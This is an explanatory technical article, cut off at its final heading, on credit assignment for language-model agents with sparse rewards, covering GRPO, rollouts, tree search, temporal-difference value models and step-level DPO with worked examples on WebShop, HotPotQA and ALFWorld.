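# Credit assignment for language-model agents with sparse rewards: step-level preference learning and Q-value models

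## Why does one reward at the end of a task say so little about each step?

A language-model agent is a large language model that carries out a task by acting in an environment, such as a website, a terminal or a game, and reading the results. It may act dozens of times during a task, and often it learns only at the end whether it succeeded. Credit assignment is the problem of working out how much each action contributed to that result, so that training can make helpful actions more likely and harmful ones less likely. The problem comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trial, error and reward. It is much older than language models, but it has recently become an active research topic again. In the survey *From Reasoning to Agentic*, Zhang (2026) counted 56 credit-assignment methods for language models between January 2024 and July 2026.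 One family of methods trains a model on pairs of actions, one better and one worse, and then scores any new action by how much more probable it is under the trained model than under the original model.

### A shopping task

*WebShop* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) is a simulated online shop with 1.18 million real products and 12,087 written shopping instructions. The agent types search queries and clicks buttons, such as a product, a colour, the next page or "back to search". The episode ends when the agent clicks "Buy", and a program then compares the purchase with the instruction.

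*Enhancing Decision-Making for LLM Agents via Step-Level Q-Value Models* (Zhai, Yang and colleagues, 2024) shows two runs of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini on an instruction to buy black anti-slip women's sandals for under 50 dollars. Both runs begin with nearly the same search. In one, the agent then clicked on a pair of black pumps at 100 dollars, noted the mistake, did nothing useful for the rest of the run and received a reward of 0. In the other, where a scoring model picked among five candidate actions, the agent clicked on a pair of anti-slip sandals, selected black, bought them and received a reward of 1. The rewards differ even though the searches were nearly the same, so we can't tell from either reward whether the search was good.

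A *step* is one action followed by one *observation*, the text that the environment returns. Some papers call this a "turn". An action usually runs to many tokens, the word pieces that a model reads and writes, because the agent tends to write out its reasoning first. The *history* hₜ is the instruction and all actions and observations before step t. The *policy* π(aₜ | hₜ) is the probability distribution from which the agent draws its next action, so the same agent with the same history can act differently on two tries. A *trajectory* τ is the whole sequence of steps in one attempt. The *outcome reward* R(τ) is the score at the end, and rewards are *sparse* when that is the only score.

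WebShop's outcome reward lies between 0 and 1:

r = r_type × (matching attributes + matching options + 1 if the price fits) / (attributes wanted + options wanted + 1)

The factor r_type is low when the product is entirely the wrong kind. The attributes are short labels, such as "waterproof", that the agent never sees. Suppose the sandals instruction has one attribute (anti-slip) and one option (black). An agent that buys the right sandals but forgets to choose the colour scores 2/3. This score is more informative than just recording a failure, but it still doesn't identify the step where the agent went wrong.

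### State value, action value and advantage

Reinforcement learning has standard quantities for what a step is worth, which Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) set out for language models in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*. With an outcome reward only, and no discount for rewards that come late, they reduce to:

V(h) = the expected value of R, given the history h

Q(h, a) = the expected value of R, given the history h and the action a

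A(h, a) = Q(h, a) − V(h)

V is the *state value*, Q is the *action value* and A is the *advantage*, which is how much better an action is than the agent's average behaviour at that point. All three are defined assuming that the agent follows its current policy afterwards. A step's value therefore depends on the agent, since a position that is nearly hopeless for a weak agent may be easy for a strong one.

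Suppose a run's success depends on one search, for which the agent is equally likely to pick query A or query B. Runs succeed with probability 0.6 after query A and 0.2 after query B. The value V before the choice is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.4, so the advantage is +0.2 for query A and −0.2 for query B.

An observer can't see these numbers, only a 1 or a 0 at the end of each run. The two queries' outcomes overlap a good deal: B accounts for a quarter of all the successes, and A for a third of all the failures. Telling the queries apart by two standard errors takes about ten runs with each. This is an easy case, because the gap between the queries is large and the observer already knows which step to watch.

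A little algebra shows exactly how much the final reward leaves open. Assume that the next observation follows with certainty from the history and the action. Then Q(hₜ, aₜ) = V(hₜ₊₁), because an action is worth whatever the position it leads to is worth. Add up the advantages along a run of n steps, and each intermediate value appears once with a plus and once with a minus, and cancels:

A₁ + A₂ + … + Aₙ = R − V(h₁)

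The reward determines only the sum of the advantages, not how much each step contributed. In the example, the advantages in every successful run add up to 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. If the run went through A, the query contributed +0.2 and what came later contributed +0.4; if it went through B, the contributions were −0.2 and +0.8. A 20-step run gives one equation with 20 unknowns, and when the observations are partly random, each step also adds an unknown amount of luck.

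### Equal credit for every step

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is the method against which most of the work in this area measures itself. It comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on training language models to solve mathematics problems. The older standard method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), trains a second model to estimate V, and that model is typically about as large as the policy itself. GRPO does without it. The model attempts the same question several times, and the average reward of the group serves as the baseline:

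credit of attempt i = (Rᵢ − group mean) / group standard deviation

Every token of the attempt receives this one number. Training then pushes the log-probability of each token up or down in proportion to it.

Apply this to an agent and four runs of the two-query task, with rewards 1, 1, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.5, so before the division every step of a successful run gets +0.5 and every step of a failed run gets −0.5. (The standard deviation here is also 0.5, so scaling turns these into +1 and −1.)

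| Run | Query | Reward | Credit for every step, before scaling | True advantage of the query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 1 | +0.5 | +0.2 |
| 2 | B | 1 | +0.5 | −0.2 |
| 3 | A | 0 | −0.5 | +0.2 |
| 4 | B | 0 | −0.5 | −0.2 |

In this group the two queries receive equal credit, so the agent learns nothing about the choice that matters. Suppose also that in run 1 the agent opened a product description it didn't need and went back. That detour has a true advantage of zero, but it gets +0.5 like every other step in the run.

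Giving every step in a run equal credit still favours the right steps on average. Over very many groups of four, steps with query A receive an average of +0.15 and steps with query B −0.15. The sizes fall short of 0.2 only because each run counts towards its own baseline. A detour that makes no difference averages out to zero. GRPO's problem here is therefore mostly noise, which more runs would reduce, but each run takes compute. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 attempts at each question. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), GRPO generally uses far more samples per prompt than its predecessors because it relies entirely on comparing samples with their peers. Groups are smaller for agents. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026) used eight runs per task in *Matched-Context Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*.

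When every step gets credit based on the final result, many steps get credit of the wrong sign. In *Beyond Trajectory-Level Attribution*, Cheng, He and colleagues (2026) counted these steps early in training on ALFWorld, a text-based household game, with eight runs per task and at most 50 steps per run. In successful runs, 65.3% of the steps did not advance the task but still received positive credit. In failed runs, 22.0% of the steps advanced the task but received negative credit. The first figure may overstate the problem, because an agent wanders most at the start of training, and a look into an empty drawer may count as no progress even though it was sensible to try. Even allowing generously for this, much of what the agent learns from any one successful run is to repeat steps that did not help.

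*Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (Feng, Xue and colleagues, 2025) points out that dividing by the standard deviation adds another distortion. When nearly all runs in a group end the same way, the standard deviation is small and the credits become large. A single success among eight runs gets about +2.6, while each success in an evenly split group gets +1, so very easy and very hard tasks affect the model most. Feng and colleagues therefore also tried leaving the division out, which helped in some settings but not others.

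### The reference model, the KL penalty and the Bradley-Terry model

The GRPO loss has a second part, which matters a great deal for the methods that follow. A *reference model* is a fixed copy against which one compares the model in training, usually the model as it stood before reinforcement learning began. The *KL penalty* (after Kullback and Leibler) charges the policy for drifting away from it. At a history h, the penalty is β times the average, over actions that the policy would take, of

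log [π(a | h) / π_ref(a | h)]

and β sets how strict it is. If the reference model picks queries A and B half the time each and the trained model picks A nine times out of ten, the average comes to about 0.37; if the two models agree, it is zero. The purpose is to keep the policy from chasing flaws in the reward. *DeepSeekMath* set β to 0.04 and Zhang and colleagues to 0.01, so in these experiments it is a light leash.

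WebShop can compute its reward by formula, but for many tasks no formula exists, and people find it easier to say which of two outputs is better than to put a number on either. The *Bradley-Terry model* turns such comparisons into scores. It assumes that each output has a hidden score s, and that the probability of preferring output 1 to output 2 is

σ(s₁ − s₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s₁ − s₂)))

If two options have equal scores, each has a 50% predicted chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring option's chance to about 73%. The prediction depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding the same amount to both doesn't change it. Common reward models learn their scores by fitting this formula to preference data, and direct preference optimisation (DPO) combines it with the KL penalty.

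### What makes agents harder than single answers

GRPO did well on mathematics while giving equal credit to every token, so equal credit is clearly survivable. An agent's task differs from a single written answer in several ways, and the plainest is length. Zhang's survey gives these typical ranges:

| Setting | Turns | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 1 | 200–800 |
| MATH (harder mathematics) | 1 | 1,000–5,000 |
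| AIME and other competitions | 1 | 10,000–30,000+ |
| ALFWorld, WebShop | 5–20 | 5,000–30,000 |
| WebArena (tasks on websites) | 10–30 | 30,000–100,000 |
| SWE-bench (software repair) | 20–100+ | 100,000–500,000+ |
| OSWorld (desktop computer use) | 50–100 | 200,000–1,000,000 |

In studies from 2026, agents typically took dozens of turns or tool calls per task. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) reports that a model with 30 billion parameters took a median of 39 to 42 turns on SWE-bench, and one with 550 billion took 70 to 74. In *Interlock* (2026), the average run used about 28 turns, 42 calls to outside tools and 84,000 tokens. In the computer-use tasks of *WeaveBench* (2026), the best run for each task took a median of 76 tool calls, with a range from 14 to 471.

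For credit assignment, the number of turns is a better guide than the number of tokens, since each turn is a decision. In the multi-hour programming runs of *SWE-Marathon* (2026), cumulative input reached millions and sometimes hundreds of millions of tokens, but the models wrote only about 0.5% of the total. The rest was mostly old context that the software around the model resends with every call. Zhang notes that the noise also depends on the baseline and on how the steps vary together, so there is no fixed rule for how it grows with the number of turns.

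Steps also differ in how much they affect the outcome. Picking the wrong tool at turn 3 may make the run fail, while a clumsy output format at turn 30 may have no effect. Often the decisive steps can be recognised only afterwards.

A second difficulty is that an agent sees only part of its environment, such as the results of a database query but not the database itself. A failed run may reflect a bad decision, missing information that no action could have supplied, or reasonable exploration that found nothing, and the reward is 0 in each case. Zhang also proves that when a choice depended on something missing from the log, no method that uses only the log can tell whether that choice deserves positive or negative credit. For example, a sign in a shop might point left on half the days and right on the others, and an agent that follows it always finds the product, but the log omits the sign.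 The left-hand department might have the product every day and the right-hand one only when the sign points there, or the reverse. The log is identical in both cases, but the better choice for an agent that cannot see the sign is opposite. If the log holds everything the model read, hidden state makes comparisons between choices noisier but doesn't invalidate them.

Judging a single step is also harder when an agent's actions can't be undone. One can cut a written solution at any word and have the model write new endings to measure directly what the last step was worth. Doing this with an agent also requires restoring the environment to its earlier state, but web pages change between visits, calls to outside services fail or time out, and sent messages can't be recalled. WebShop is easier in this respect because its pages and search engine respond the same way every time, so good results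 there leave this difficulty largely untested.

Finally, an agent's intermediate steps are hard to check. A reader can verify a line of algebra without knowing how the proof ends, but whether a search query was good depends on what it returns and how the agent uses the results. Agents therefore lack the kind of supervision that had worked best in mathematics, where a *process reward model* scores each step as right or wrong.

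### Reading results on WebShop, HotPotQA and ALFWorld

Most of the evidence on step-level methods comes from three benchmarks. Papers report two figures for WebShop. The *score* is the average reward, sometimes multiplied by 100, and the *success rate* is the share of runs with a reward of exactly 1. The two can move in opposite directions. When Zhang and colleagues added their method to a baseline with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the success rate rose from 77.0% to 78.1% while the score fell from 88.8 to 86.8.

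*HotpotQA* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018) introduced a reading test of about 113,000 questions, most of which require facts from more than one Wikipedia article. One question asks for the earlier band of the Mother Love Bone member who died shortly before the release of the album "Apple". The reader must first identify the singer and then find his earlier band. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) turned the test into an agent task by withholding the articles and allowing three actions: search for an article, look up a phrase in it, and finish with an answer. Zhai and colleagues allow seven steps and give a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. With only these two values, it is harder to make fine distinctions between steps than with WebShop's graded reward.

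*ALFWorld* (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) turns a simulated household into a text game. The agent gets a goal, such as putting a washed apple in the fridge, and issues commands like "goto", "open" and "clean". The text describes only the agent's current location and the effect of its last command, so the agent spends much of the task searching. There are six types of task, with 3,553 tasks for training, 140 test tasks in rooms seen in training and 134 in new rooms. Agent papers usually score each run 1 for success or 0 for failure.

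ALFWorld and WebShop are small environments by current standards, and ALFWorld is nearly saturated. In October 2026, Zhang and colleagues reached 96.3% success on ALFWorld and 81.2% on WebShop with a 7-billion-parameter model. In 2022, the best WebShop agent succeeded 29% of the time and expert human shoppers 59.6%, though on a different sample of tasks. Step limits also differ: Zhai and colleagues stop a WebShop run after 10 steps, and Zhang and colleagues after 15. The human experts visited 11.3 pages on average and 114 in one case. Comparisons within one paper are therefore much more reliable than comparisons between papers.

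## How can a final reward be turned into a value for each step?

The most direct way to find out what a step was worth is to return to the position it led to and let the agent finish the task from there several times. Each of these continuations is a *rollout*. The average final reward of K rollouts estimates the value of the position:

V̂(h) = (R₁ + R₂ + … + R_K) / K

*Monte Carlo estimation* values a position by running K rollouts from it and averaging their final rewards. The estimate is unbiased even with a single rollout, and adding more only reduces its variance. If an action always leads to the same next position, its advantage is the estimate after the action minus the estimate before it. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) uses this procedure to train models on mathematics problems.

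### The noise in five rollouts

In the earlier example, search query A leads to success with probability 0.6 and query B with probability 0.2. With five rollouts after each, A looks better about 86% of the time, B looks better about 4% of the time, and the two tie about 10% of the time.

Five rollouts work well here because the gap between A's and B's success rates is wide. If B led to success half the time, it would beat A in 26% of comparisons and tie in another 24%, so A, the better query, would come out ahead only half the time. Small gaps are usual, at least in mathematics, where Kazemnejad's group found that most steps in a solution barely change the chance of a correct answer. The error shrinks with the square root of K, so halving it takes four times as many rollouts.

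More rollouts don't fix every problem with Monte Carlo labels. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) lists two further weaknesses in reasoning tasks. Labels for early steps are less accurate because more uncertainty lies ahead, and a rollout can reach the right answer by an invalid path. For example, a rollout still counts as a success if the agent misreads the shopping instruction but buys the right sandals by chance.

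Rollouts are also slow. Suppose a run takes 20 steps and every rollout also finishes at step 20. Five rollouts after each step then require 5 × (19 + 18 + … + 1) = 950 more steps to label the original 20. *ProAct* (2026) reports that a model with 4 billion parameters needs 3 to 6 seconds per step, so this one run would take between 48 and 95 minutes to label if nothing ran in parallel. *ProAct* avoids this delay by choosing the actions in its rollouts at random. However, random rollouts estimate a position's value for a random player, so a position from which a competent agent would usually win may look hopeless.

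### Labelling steps with tree search

Zhai and colleagues distribute their rollouts more selectively by using *Monte Carlo tree search*, which the Go program AlphaGo also used. The search arranges many attempts at one task in a tree. Each branch is an action, and each node is a position that stores a visit count N and an average reward V. One iteration has four stages.

The first is selection. The search starts at the root, which is the bare instruction, and moves down the tree, always to the child with the highest value of

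UCT(s) = V(s) + √(η ln N(parent) / N(s))

UCT stands for "upper confidence bounds applied to trees". The first term favours actions that have done well, and the second favours actions that the search has rarely tried. The parameter η, set to 2 here, controls the balance between them. Suppose the search has tried query A eight times with five successes and query B twice with no successes. A scores 0.63 + 0.76 = 1.38 and B scores 0 + 1.52 = 1.52, so the search tries B again. If B fails a third time, its score drops to 1.26 while A's rises to 1.40, and the search goes back to A.

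At the end of the path comes expansion. The agent samples five possible next actions, and the environment executes each of them, which adds five new nodes. In the evaluation stage, the agent plays on from the new nodes until the task ends or the run reaches its step limit. A run that hits the limit gets a fixed negative reward. Finally, backpropagation passes each result up the tree. Every node on the path adds one to its visit count and updates its running average:

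V ← (V × (N − 1) + r) / N

where N is the new count. The search repeats all this up to 30 times per task.

The label for an action is then the value of the node below it. No action before the last earns a reward, and the environment is deterministic, so the value of an action equals the value of the state it leads to, Q(s, a) = V(s′). If a website responded differently on each visit, the node would hold only one of the possible responses, and its value would be a noisier estimate of Q(s, a).

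These labels also differ systematically from the true Q. UCT sends more rollouts down the promising branches, so the averages near the root tend to reflect somewhat better choices than the real agent would make. The penalty for running out of steps makes dithering worse than quickly buying the wrong product, although both would ordinarily earn nothing. Zhai and colleagues accept that 30 iterations may not give accurate Q values and use the tree only to rank actions. They trace the finished run with the highest reward back to the root. At each depth, the action on this path becomes the preferred one, even if another action has a higher Q, and the alternative with the lowest estimated Q becomes the rejected one.

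### Stopping at the first success

The search stops as soon as any run earns the full reward of 1. This saves a lot of computation, but one lucky run can then determine the labels. Suppose the search alternates between queries A and B, starting with either at random, and stops at the first success. That success comes through B about 21% of the time, and B then becomes the preferred action. With five rollouts each, B scored higher than A only 4% of the time.

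Early stopping also inflates values along the successful path, because the last rollout is always a success. If the search tried only query B until it succeeded, the expected average reward would be 0.40, twice the true value.

On HotPotQA, where the reward is either 0 or 1, actions off the successful path are ranked less reliably. The search stops at the first successful run, so an action tried only in earlier runs has a value of zero or less, however good it was. Among such actions, those whose runs most often hit the step limit get the lowest values, so the rejected action may just be one that led to long runs. WebShop's partial rewards preserve more of the ranking, since an action that led to nearly the right product still scores well. Consistent with this, a model that Zhai and colleagues trained on the resulting pairs ranked 83% of new pairs correctly on WebShop and 67% on HotPotQA.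 They attribute the difference to the binary reward and early stopping.

*AgentRM* (Xia, Fan and colleagues, 2025) addresses some of these problems with fairly simple changes. It builds similar trees but averages several complete rollouts for each new node, merges identical actions, and discards positions with too few visits. It then trains a model to predict the values themselves, whereas Zhai's group uses only their ranking. These changes make the labels steadier but require more rollouts per node.

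### Learning values from whole runs

*Temporal-difference learning* needs no extra rollouts. It trains a model on ordinary complete runs to predict each step's value, correcting each prediction with later predictions and the reward from the same run. If predictions tend to rise from 0.4 to 0.7 between one step and the next, the earlier prediction was probably too low.

Xi, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *AgentPRM*, use this approach to train a process reward model for agents. They argue that an agent's action is seldom simply right or wrong, since a bad click can often be undone with the back button, and they score it on two quantities instead. *Promise* is Q, and *progress* is the advantage. Under the same assumptions as in the tree search, V at one step equals Q at the step before, so

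progress = Q(hₜ, aₜ) − Q(hₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)

Write Mₜ for the model's prediction at step t and Q̂ₜ for its training target. The loss has one term for each quantity:

½ (Mₜ − Q̂ₜ)² + β [(Mₜ − Mₜ₋₁) − (Q̂ₜ − Q̂ₜ₋₁)]²

with β = 1. A model that predicted every Q perfectly would get progress right automatically. The second term matters because real predictions contain errors, and it penalises errors in the change from one step to the next.

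The targets come from *generalized advantage estimation*, which adds up the changes in prediction over the rest of the run and gives less weight to later ones. Leaving out the discount for late rewards, the formulas are

δₜ = Mₜ − Mₜ₋₁

Âₜ = δₜ + λδₜ₊₁ + λ²δₜ₊₂ + …

Q̂ₜ = Mₜ₋₁ + Âₜ

with λ = 0.95. At the last step T, the target is the reward R itself. (The paper's formula for δ, taken literally, adds the reward to the last prediction. The calculation below follows the usual convention, in which the reward replaces it.)

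Collecting terms shows what the model is learning from:

Q̂ₜ = (1 − λ)(Mₜ + λMₜ₊₁ + … + λ^(T−t−1) M_T₋₁) + λ^(T−t) R

Each target is a weighted average of the model's own predictions and the final reward. WebShop runs in these experiments last at most six rounds, so the reward has a weight of at least 0.95⁵ = 0.77, even at the first step. In a 20-step run, its weight at the first step is 0.38.

A single short run gives all its steps nearly the same label, which is also the problem with equal credit. Fitting one model to many runs lets it learn different values for different steps. If query A appears in runs with targets near 1 about 60% of the time and near 0 the rest, the prediction with the smallest squared error is about 0.6. The model averages over these runs instead of over extra rollouts from each step. It can also pool similar steps from different tasks, but if it pools steps that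 only look similar, the resulting errors feed back into later targets.

### AgentPRM against Monte Carlo labels

Xi and colleagues tested AgentPRM on WebShop, BabyAI (a grid world with doors, keys and boxes) and TextCraft (making items from Minecraft recipes). One test used *beam search*, which keeps several partial runs, samples several next actions for each and retains those the scoring model rates highest. With eight partial runs, eight actions for each and a 3-billion-parameter agent, AgentPRM reached 76.0% success on WebShop, compared with 54.5% for a model trained to predict each run's reward from each of its steps. On TextCraft the figures were 56.7% and 44.3%, and on BabyAI they were nearly equal, at 89.8 and 89.1.

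The WebShop gain is surprisingly large, given that AgentPRM's targets there are mostly the final reward too. The progress term explains some of the gain, since removing the term lowered performance on the agent tasks.

They also compared their temporal-difference labels with Monte Carlo labels. For the Monte Carlo labels, they took one run per task and made 16 rollouts from each step. For the temporal-difference labels, they took 16 whole runs per task. "Best of 64" in the table means the agent makes 64 complete attempts and the scoring model picks one.

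| Task | Tokens for Monte Carlo labels, relative to temporal differences | Best of 64: Monte Carlo / temporal differences | Beam search, 8 × 8: Monte Carlo / temporal differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 1.9× | 72.0 / 74.0 | 70.5 / 76.0 |
| BabyAI | 2.8× | 93.1 / 94.4 | 88.3 / 89.8 |
| Mathematics | 1.5× | 65.0 / 74.7 | 70.1 / 73.4 |

Temporal differences were both cheaper and better in every row. The saving should grow with the length of the task. If every run takes n steps, 16 rollouts from each step cost about (n − 1)/2 times as much as 16 whole runs, or 9.5 times as much at 20 steps. (The paper's headline claim of more than eightfold efficiency is about something else, namely how many attempts AgentPRM needs at test time compared with other reward models.)

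The comparison of quality is weaker, because the Monte Carlo baseline is crude. It labels a step 1 if *any* of the 16 rollouts succeeds and 0 otherwise. Query A practically always gets a 1 and query B gets a 1 in 97% of cases, so the labels hide a threefold difference in success. Averaging the same 16 rollouts would have preserved that difference. The baseline also used only one starting run per task, and with 100 WebShop tasks in the test, a two-point gap could easily be due to chance. The experiment gives good evidence that temporal differences take less compute, but it leaves open whether they work better than averaged rollouts.

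Learned value models may not judge individual steps accurately. Kazemnejad and colleagues found that the value models PPO trains on mathematics problems were biased and barely better than chance at ranking alternative next steps. Replacing the value model with rollouts gave better results than ordinary PPO, in as little as a third of the time. These findings may not carry over to AgentPRM, because it learns from a fixed collection of runs, while a PPO value model has to keep up with a policy that changes throughout training. Rollouts are also much easier in mathematics, where there is no environment to restore.

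### Asking another model for the label

Another way to reduce the number of rollouts is to have a model judge each step. *STeCa* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared this with Monte Carlo labels on ALFWorld and VirtualHome, another simulated household. To find where a run goes wrong, the method estimates each action's value from five rollouts and flags any action with a lower value than the expert action before it. GPT-4o then writes a reflection that leads back to the expert's action, and the agent trains on the corrected run.

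The researchers tried three sources for the values and left the rest of the method unchanged. The figures are success rates in percent:

| Source of the step values | VirtualHome, seen | VirtualHome, unseen | ALFWorld, seen | ALFWorld, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five rollouts | 69.6 | 63.6 | 74.3 | 76.1 |
| GPT-4o | 69.1 | 62.5 | 74.1 | 74.9 |
| Trained reward model | 68.2 | 61.8 | 74.0 | 73.3 |

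Rollouts scored highest in every column, but usually by very little. On the unseen ALFWorld tasks, they beat GPT-4o by only one or two tasks. Wang and colleagues reasonably infer that cheaper labels may be good enough.

Both alternatives still relied on rollouts. GPT-4o's prompt for scoring new steps included several example steps with their Monte Carlo values, and the reward model, built on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, was trained on Monte Carlo values. The experiment therefore tested whether a model can extend a set of rollout labels to more steps.

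This is also a weak test of label quality, because labels of quite different accuracy could produce similar agents under these conditions. The method flags any drop in value, but five rollouts are too few to detect small drops reliably. If an action leaves the true chance of success at 0.6, the second of two independent estimates will still be lower than the first 37% of the time. The Monte Carlo version must therefore have flagged many harmless actions, yet it still performed best, perhaps because the correction always leads back to an expert's run.

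### What each method costs and whether it must go back

Of these methods, only temporal-difference learning gets by entirely on runs that start at the beginning.

| Method | What the agent or model must run | Must it restore an earlier state? |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Monte Carlo | Several rollouts from every step | Yes |
| Tree search, as in Zhai and colleagues | Up to 30 iterations per task, with five sampled actions in each | Yes |
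| Temporal differences, as in AgentPRM | 16 whole runs per task, then training of the value model | No |
| GPT-4o as judge, as in STeCa | A judgement from GPT-4o for each step | Only for the examples |
| Trained reward model, as in STeCa | Training, then one scoring pass per step | Only for the training data |

The last column is about labelling only. An agent that runs beam search with the finished AgentPRM model does need to copy or restore the environment, because the search continues from several positions at once. Picking the best of several complete attempts doesn't require this.

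How long restoring takes depends on the environment. Dong, Du and colleagues (2026), in *DeltaBox*, point out that in early text tasks such as HotPotQA, going back meant little more than cutting the end off the prompt. A coding agent deletes files, installs packages and leaves programs running, and editing the prompt doesn't undo these changes. In their tests on software repair, copying the files back and replaying the earlier actions took 14.2 seconds per restore, while two systems based on virtual machines took 0.4 and 0.6 seconds. With the older approaches, saving and restoring took 39–51% of a tree search's total time. DeltaBox saves only what changed between steps, which cut each restore to about 2 milliseconds and the share of total time to 1–2%.

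Restoring a state quickly only helps if the restored state is complete. In *SPROUT*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) note that resetting only the conversation and the working folder misses software that the agent installed elsewhere, so the agent's history no longer matches the state of its machine. Their system saves the whole disk and the conversation after every turn. It doesn't need to save the computer's memory because it doesn't allow programs to keep running between turns.

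An agent that uses a web browser can't follow that rule, because much of a page's state is in memory. *Where to Learn and How Far to Roll Out* (2026) describes a system that saves the browser's memory along with the files. Restoring still closes open network connections, and the paper's tests compare what the agent sees before and after, which doesn't prove that the two states are the same. When an outside service is involved, the same action may also have a different result the second time. Rollouts from a restored step may therefore start from a state that the original run never reached, and averaging more of them doesn't remove the resulting error.

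## How does preference learning work on single steps?

Zhai and colleagues trusted their tree search to rank actions but not to measure how good each one was. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) needs only a ranking. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method for single responses such as summaries, where a person marks one of two responses as better. An agent's attempt contains many actions, so DPO can compare either two whole attempts or two actions at the same point in the task.

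### From the KL penalty to a loss on pairs

The derivation starts from reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. Given a prompt x, the policy π should maximise the average, over outputs y that it would produce, of

r(x, y) − β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

where r is the reward. Without the penalty, the best policy would always produce the output with the highest reward. With it, the best policy takes the reference model's probability for each output and multiplies it by exp(r/β). These products don't generally add up to 1, so one has to divide by their sum, which is the *normalising term* Z(x):

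π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) = Σ π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β), summed over all outputs y

π* is the best policy because the objective equals β log Z(x) minus β times the KL divergence between π and π*. The first term doesn't depend on π, and the divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when π equals π*.

Nobody can compute Z(x) for a language model, because the sum runs over every possible text. DPO gets around this by solving the equation for the reward:

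r(x, y) = β log [π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards. If both outputs answer the same prompt, β log Z(x) is the same for both and cancels. Rafailov and colleagues then put the model in training, π_θ, in the place of π* and choose its parameters to make the observed preferences as probable as possible. For a preferred output y⁺ and a rejected output y⁻, the loss is

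L = −log σ( β log [π_θ(y⁺ | x) / π_ref(y⁺ | x)] − β log [π_θ(y⁻ | x) / π_ref(y⁻ | x)] )

The two search queries from earlier illustrate the cancellation. Suppose query A has a reward of 0.6, query B has a reward of 0.2, the reference model chooses each half the time, and β is 0.2. The best policy then chooses A 88% of the time, and the log-ratio scores are 0.11 for A and −0.29 for B. Each score is the reward minus β log Z, which is 0.49 for both queries, so the scores differ by 0.4, just as the rewards do.

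### Comparing whole trajectories

In *Trial and Error*, Song, Yin and colleagues (2024) applied DPO to agents with a method called exploration-based trajectory optimisation (ETO). They first train the agent to imitate expert runs (*supervised fine-tuning*). The agent then attempts every training task once. If its reward differs from the expert's, the better run becomes the preferred output and the worse run the rejected one. After training on these pairs, the agent can attempt the tasks again to produce new pairs.

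The probability of a run is the product of the probabilities of its actions, so its log-ratio is a sum over steps. (The environment writes the observations, so they don't count.) The trajectory-level loss is

L_traj = −log σ( β Σ log [π_θ(aₜ⁺ | hₜ⁺) / π_ref(aₜ⁺ | hₜ⁺)] − β Σ log [π_θ(aₜ⁻ | hₜ⁻) / π_ref(aₜ⁻ | hₜ⁻)] )

where each sum runs over all the steps of one run.

With the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, ETO raised the average reward on WebShop (times 100) from 63.1 after imitation to 67.4. The gain was larger on unfamiliar tasks in ScienceWorld, a text game about simple science experiments, where the average reward rose from 53.0 to 65.0. Performance on WebShop and ScienceWorld declined from the third round, and on ALFWorld only the first round helped. Song and colleagues suspect overfitting, since every round reuses the same tasks and expert runs. ETO also needs a competent starting agent.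 Without expert runs, it lowered untuned Llama 2's WebShop reward from 17.9 to 12.5.

Two WebShop runs from the paper show how coarse the comparison is. The instruction was to buy a hair growth treatment in the colour "3pc". One agent searched, opened a product and bought it without choosing the colour, for a reward of 0.5. The other did the same search and opened the same product, but chose "3pc" before buying and earned 1. If these runs had formed a training pair, the search would have cancelled out of the loss, because its text and history were the same in both runs. The step that opened the product would have remained, because the agents wrote different reasoning before the same click. Training would have made one wording more likely and the other less likely for no good reason.

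### Comparing two actions with one history

The step-level loss compares a preferred action a⁺ with a rejected action a⁻ after the same history h:

L_step = −log σ( β log [π_θ(a⁺ | h) / π_ref(a⁺ | h)] − β log [π_θ(a⁻ | h) / π_ref(a⁻ | h)] )

The history h now takes the place of the prompt. The normalising term Z(h) cancels because both actions follow the same history. It generally would not cancel if we compared a good click on one page with a bad click on another.

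The gradient explains what training does with such a pair. Each update raises the log-probability of the preferred action and lowers that of the rejected one, with a strength of

β × σ(score of a⁻ − score of a⁺)

where the score is the log-ratio score, β log [π_θ / π_ref]. At the start, the trained model equals the reference model, both scores are zero and the sigmoid is 0.5. It rises if the rejected action gets ahead. If the preferred action leads by three points, it falls to 0.05, and the pair has almost no further influence. Training therefore concentrates on pairs that the model still ranks wrongly. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could make the model degenerate.

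The loss depends only on the difference between the two actions' scores. If the preferred action's log-probability falls by 2 and the rejected action's falls by 12, the loss improves as much as if the preferred action's had risen by 10 and the rejected action's had not changed. Training can therefore reduce the loss while making the model less likely to take the preferred action, with the lost probability going to a third action that appears in no pair. For this reason, several step-level methods add an imitation loss on the expert's actions.

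Song and colleagues also tried a step-level version of ETO. The agent followed the expert for t − 1 steps, chose its own action at step t and played on to the end. They compared its action with the expert's using the final rewards. With the same settings as the trajectory-level version, the WebShop reward fell to 8.3, lower than the untuned model's. A learning rate ten times smaller and a β five times larger raised it to 62.8, still slightly below plain imitation.

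They blame inaccurate labels, which is plausible because the label for the agent's action comes from a single rollout. Suppose the agent's action is as good as the expert's and leads to success 60% of the time. If the expert's run succeeded, the agent's action is still labeled as rejected 40% of the time.

### Better labels for the steps

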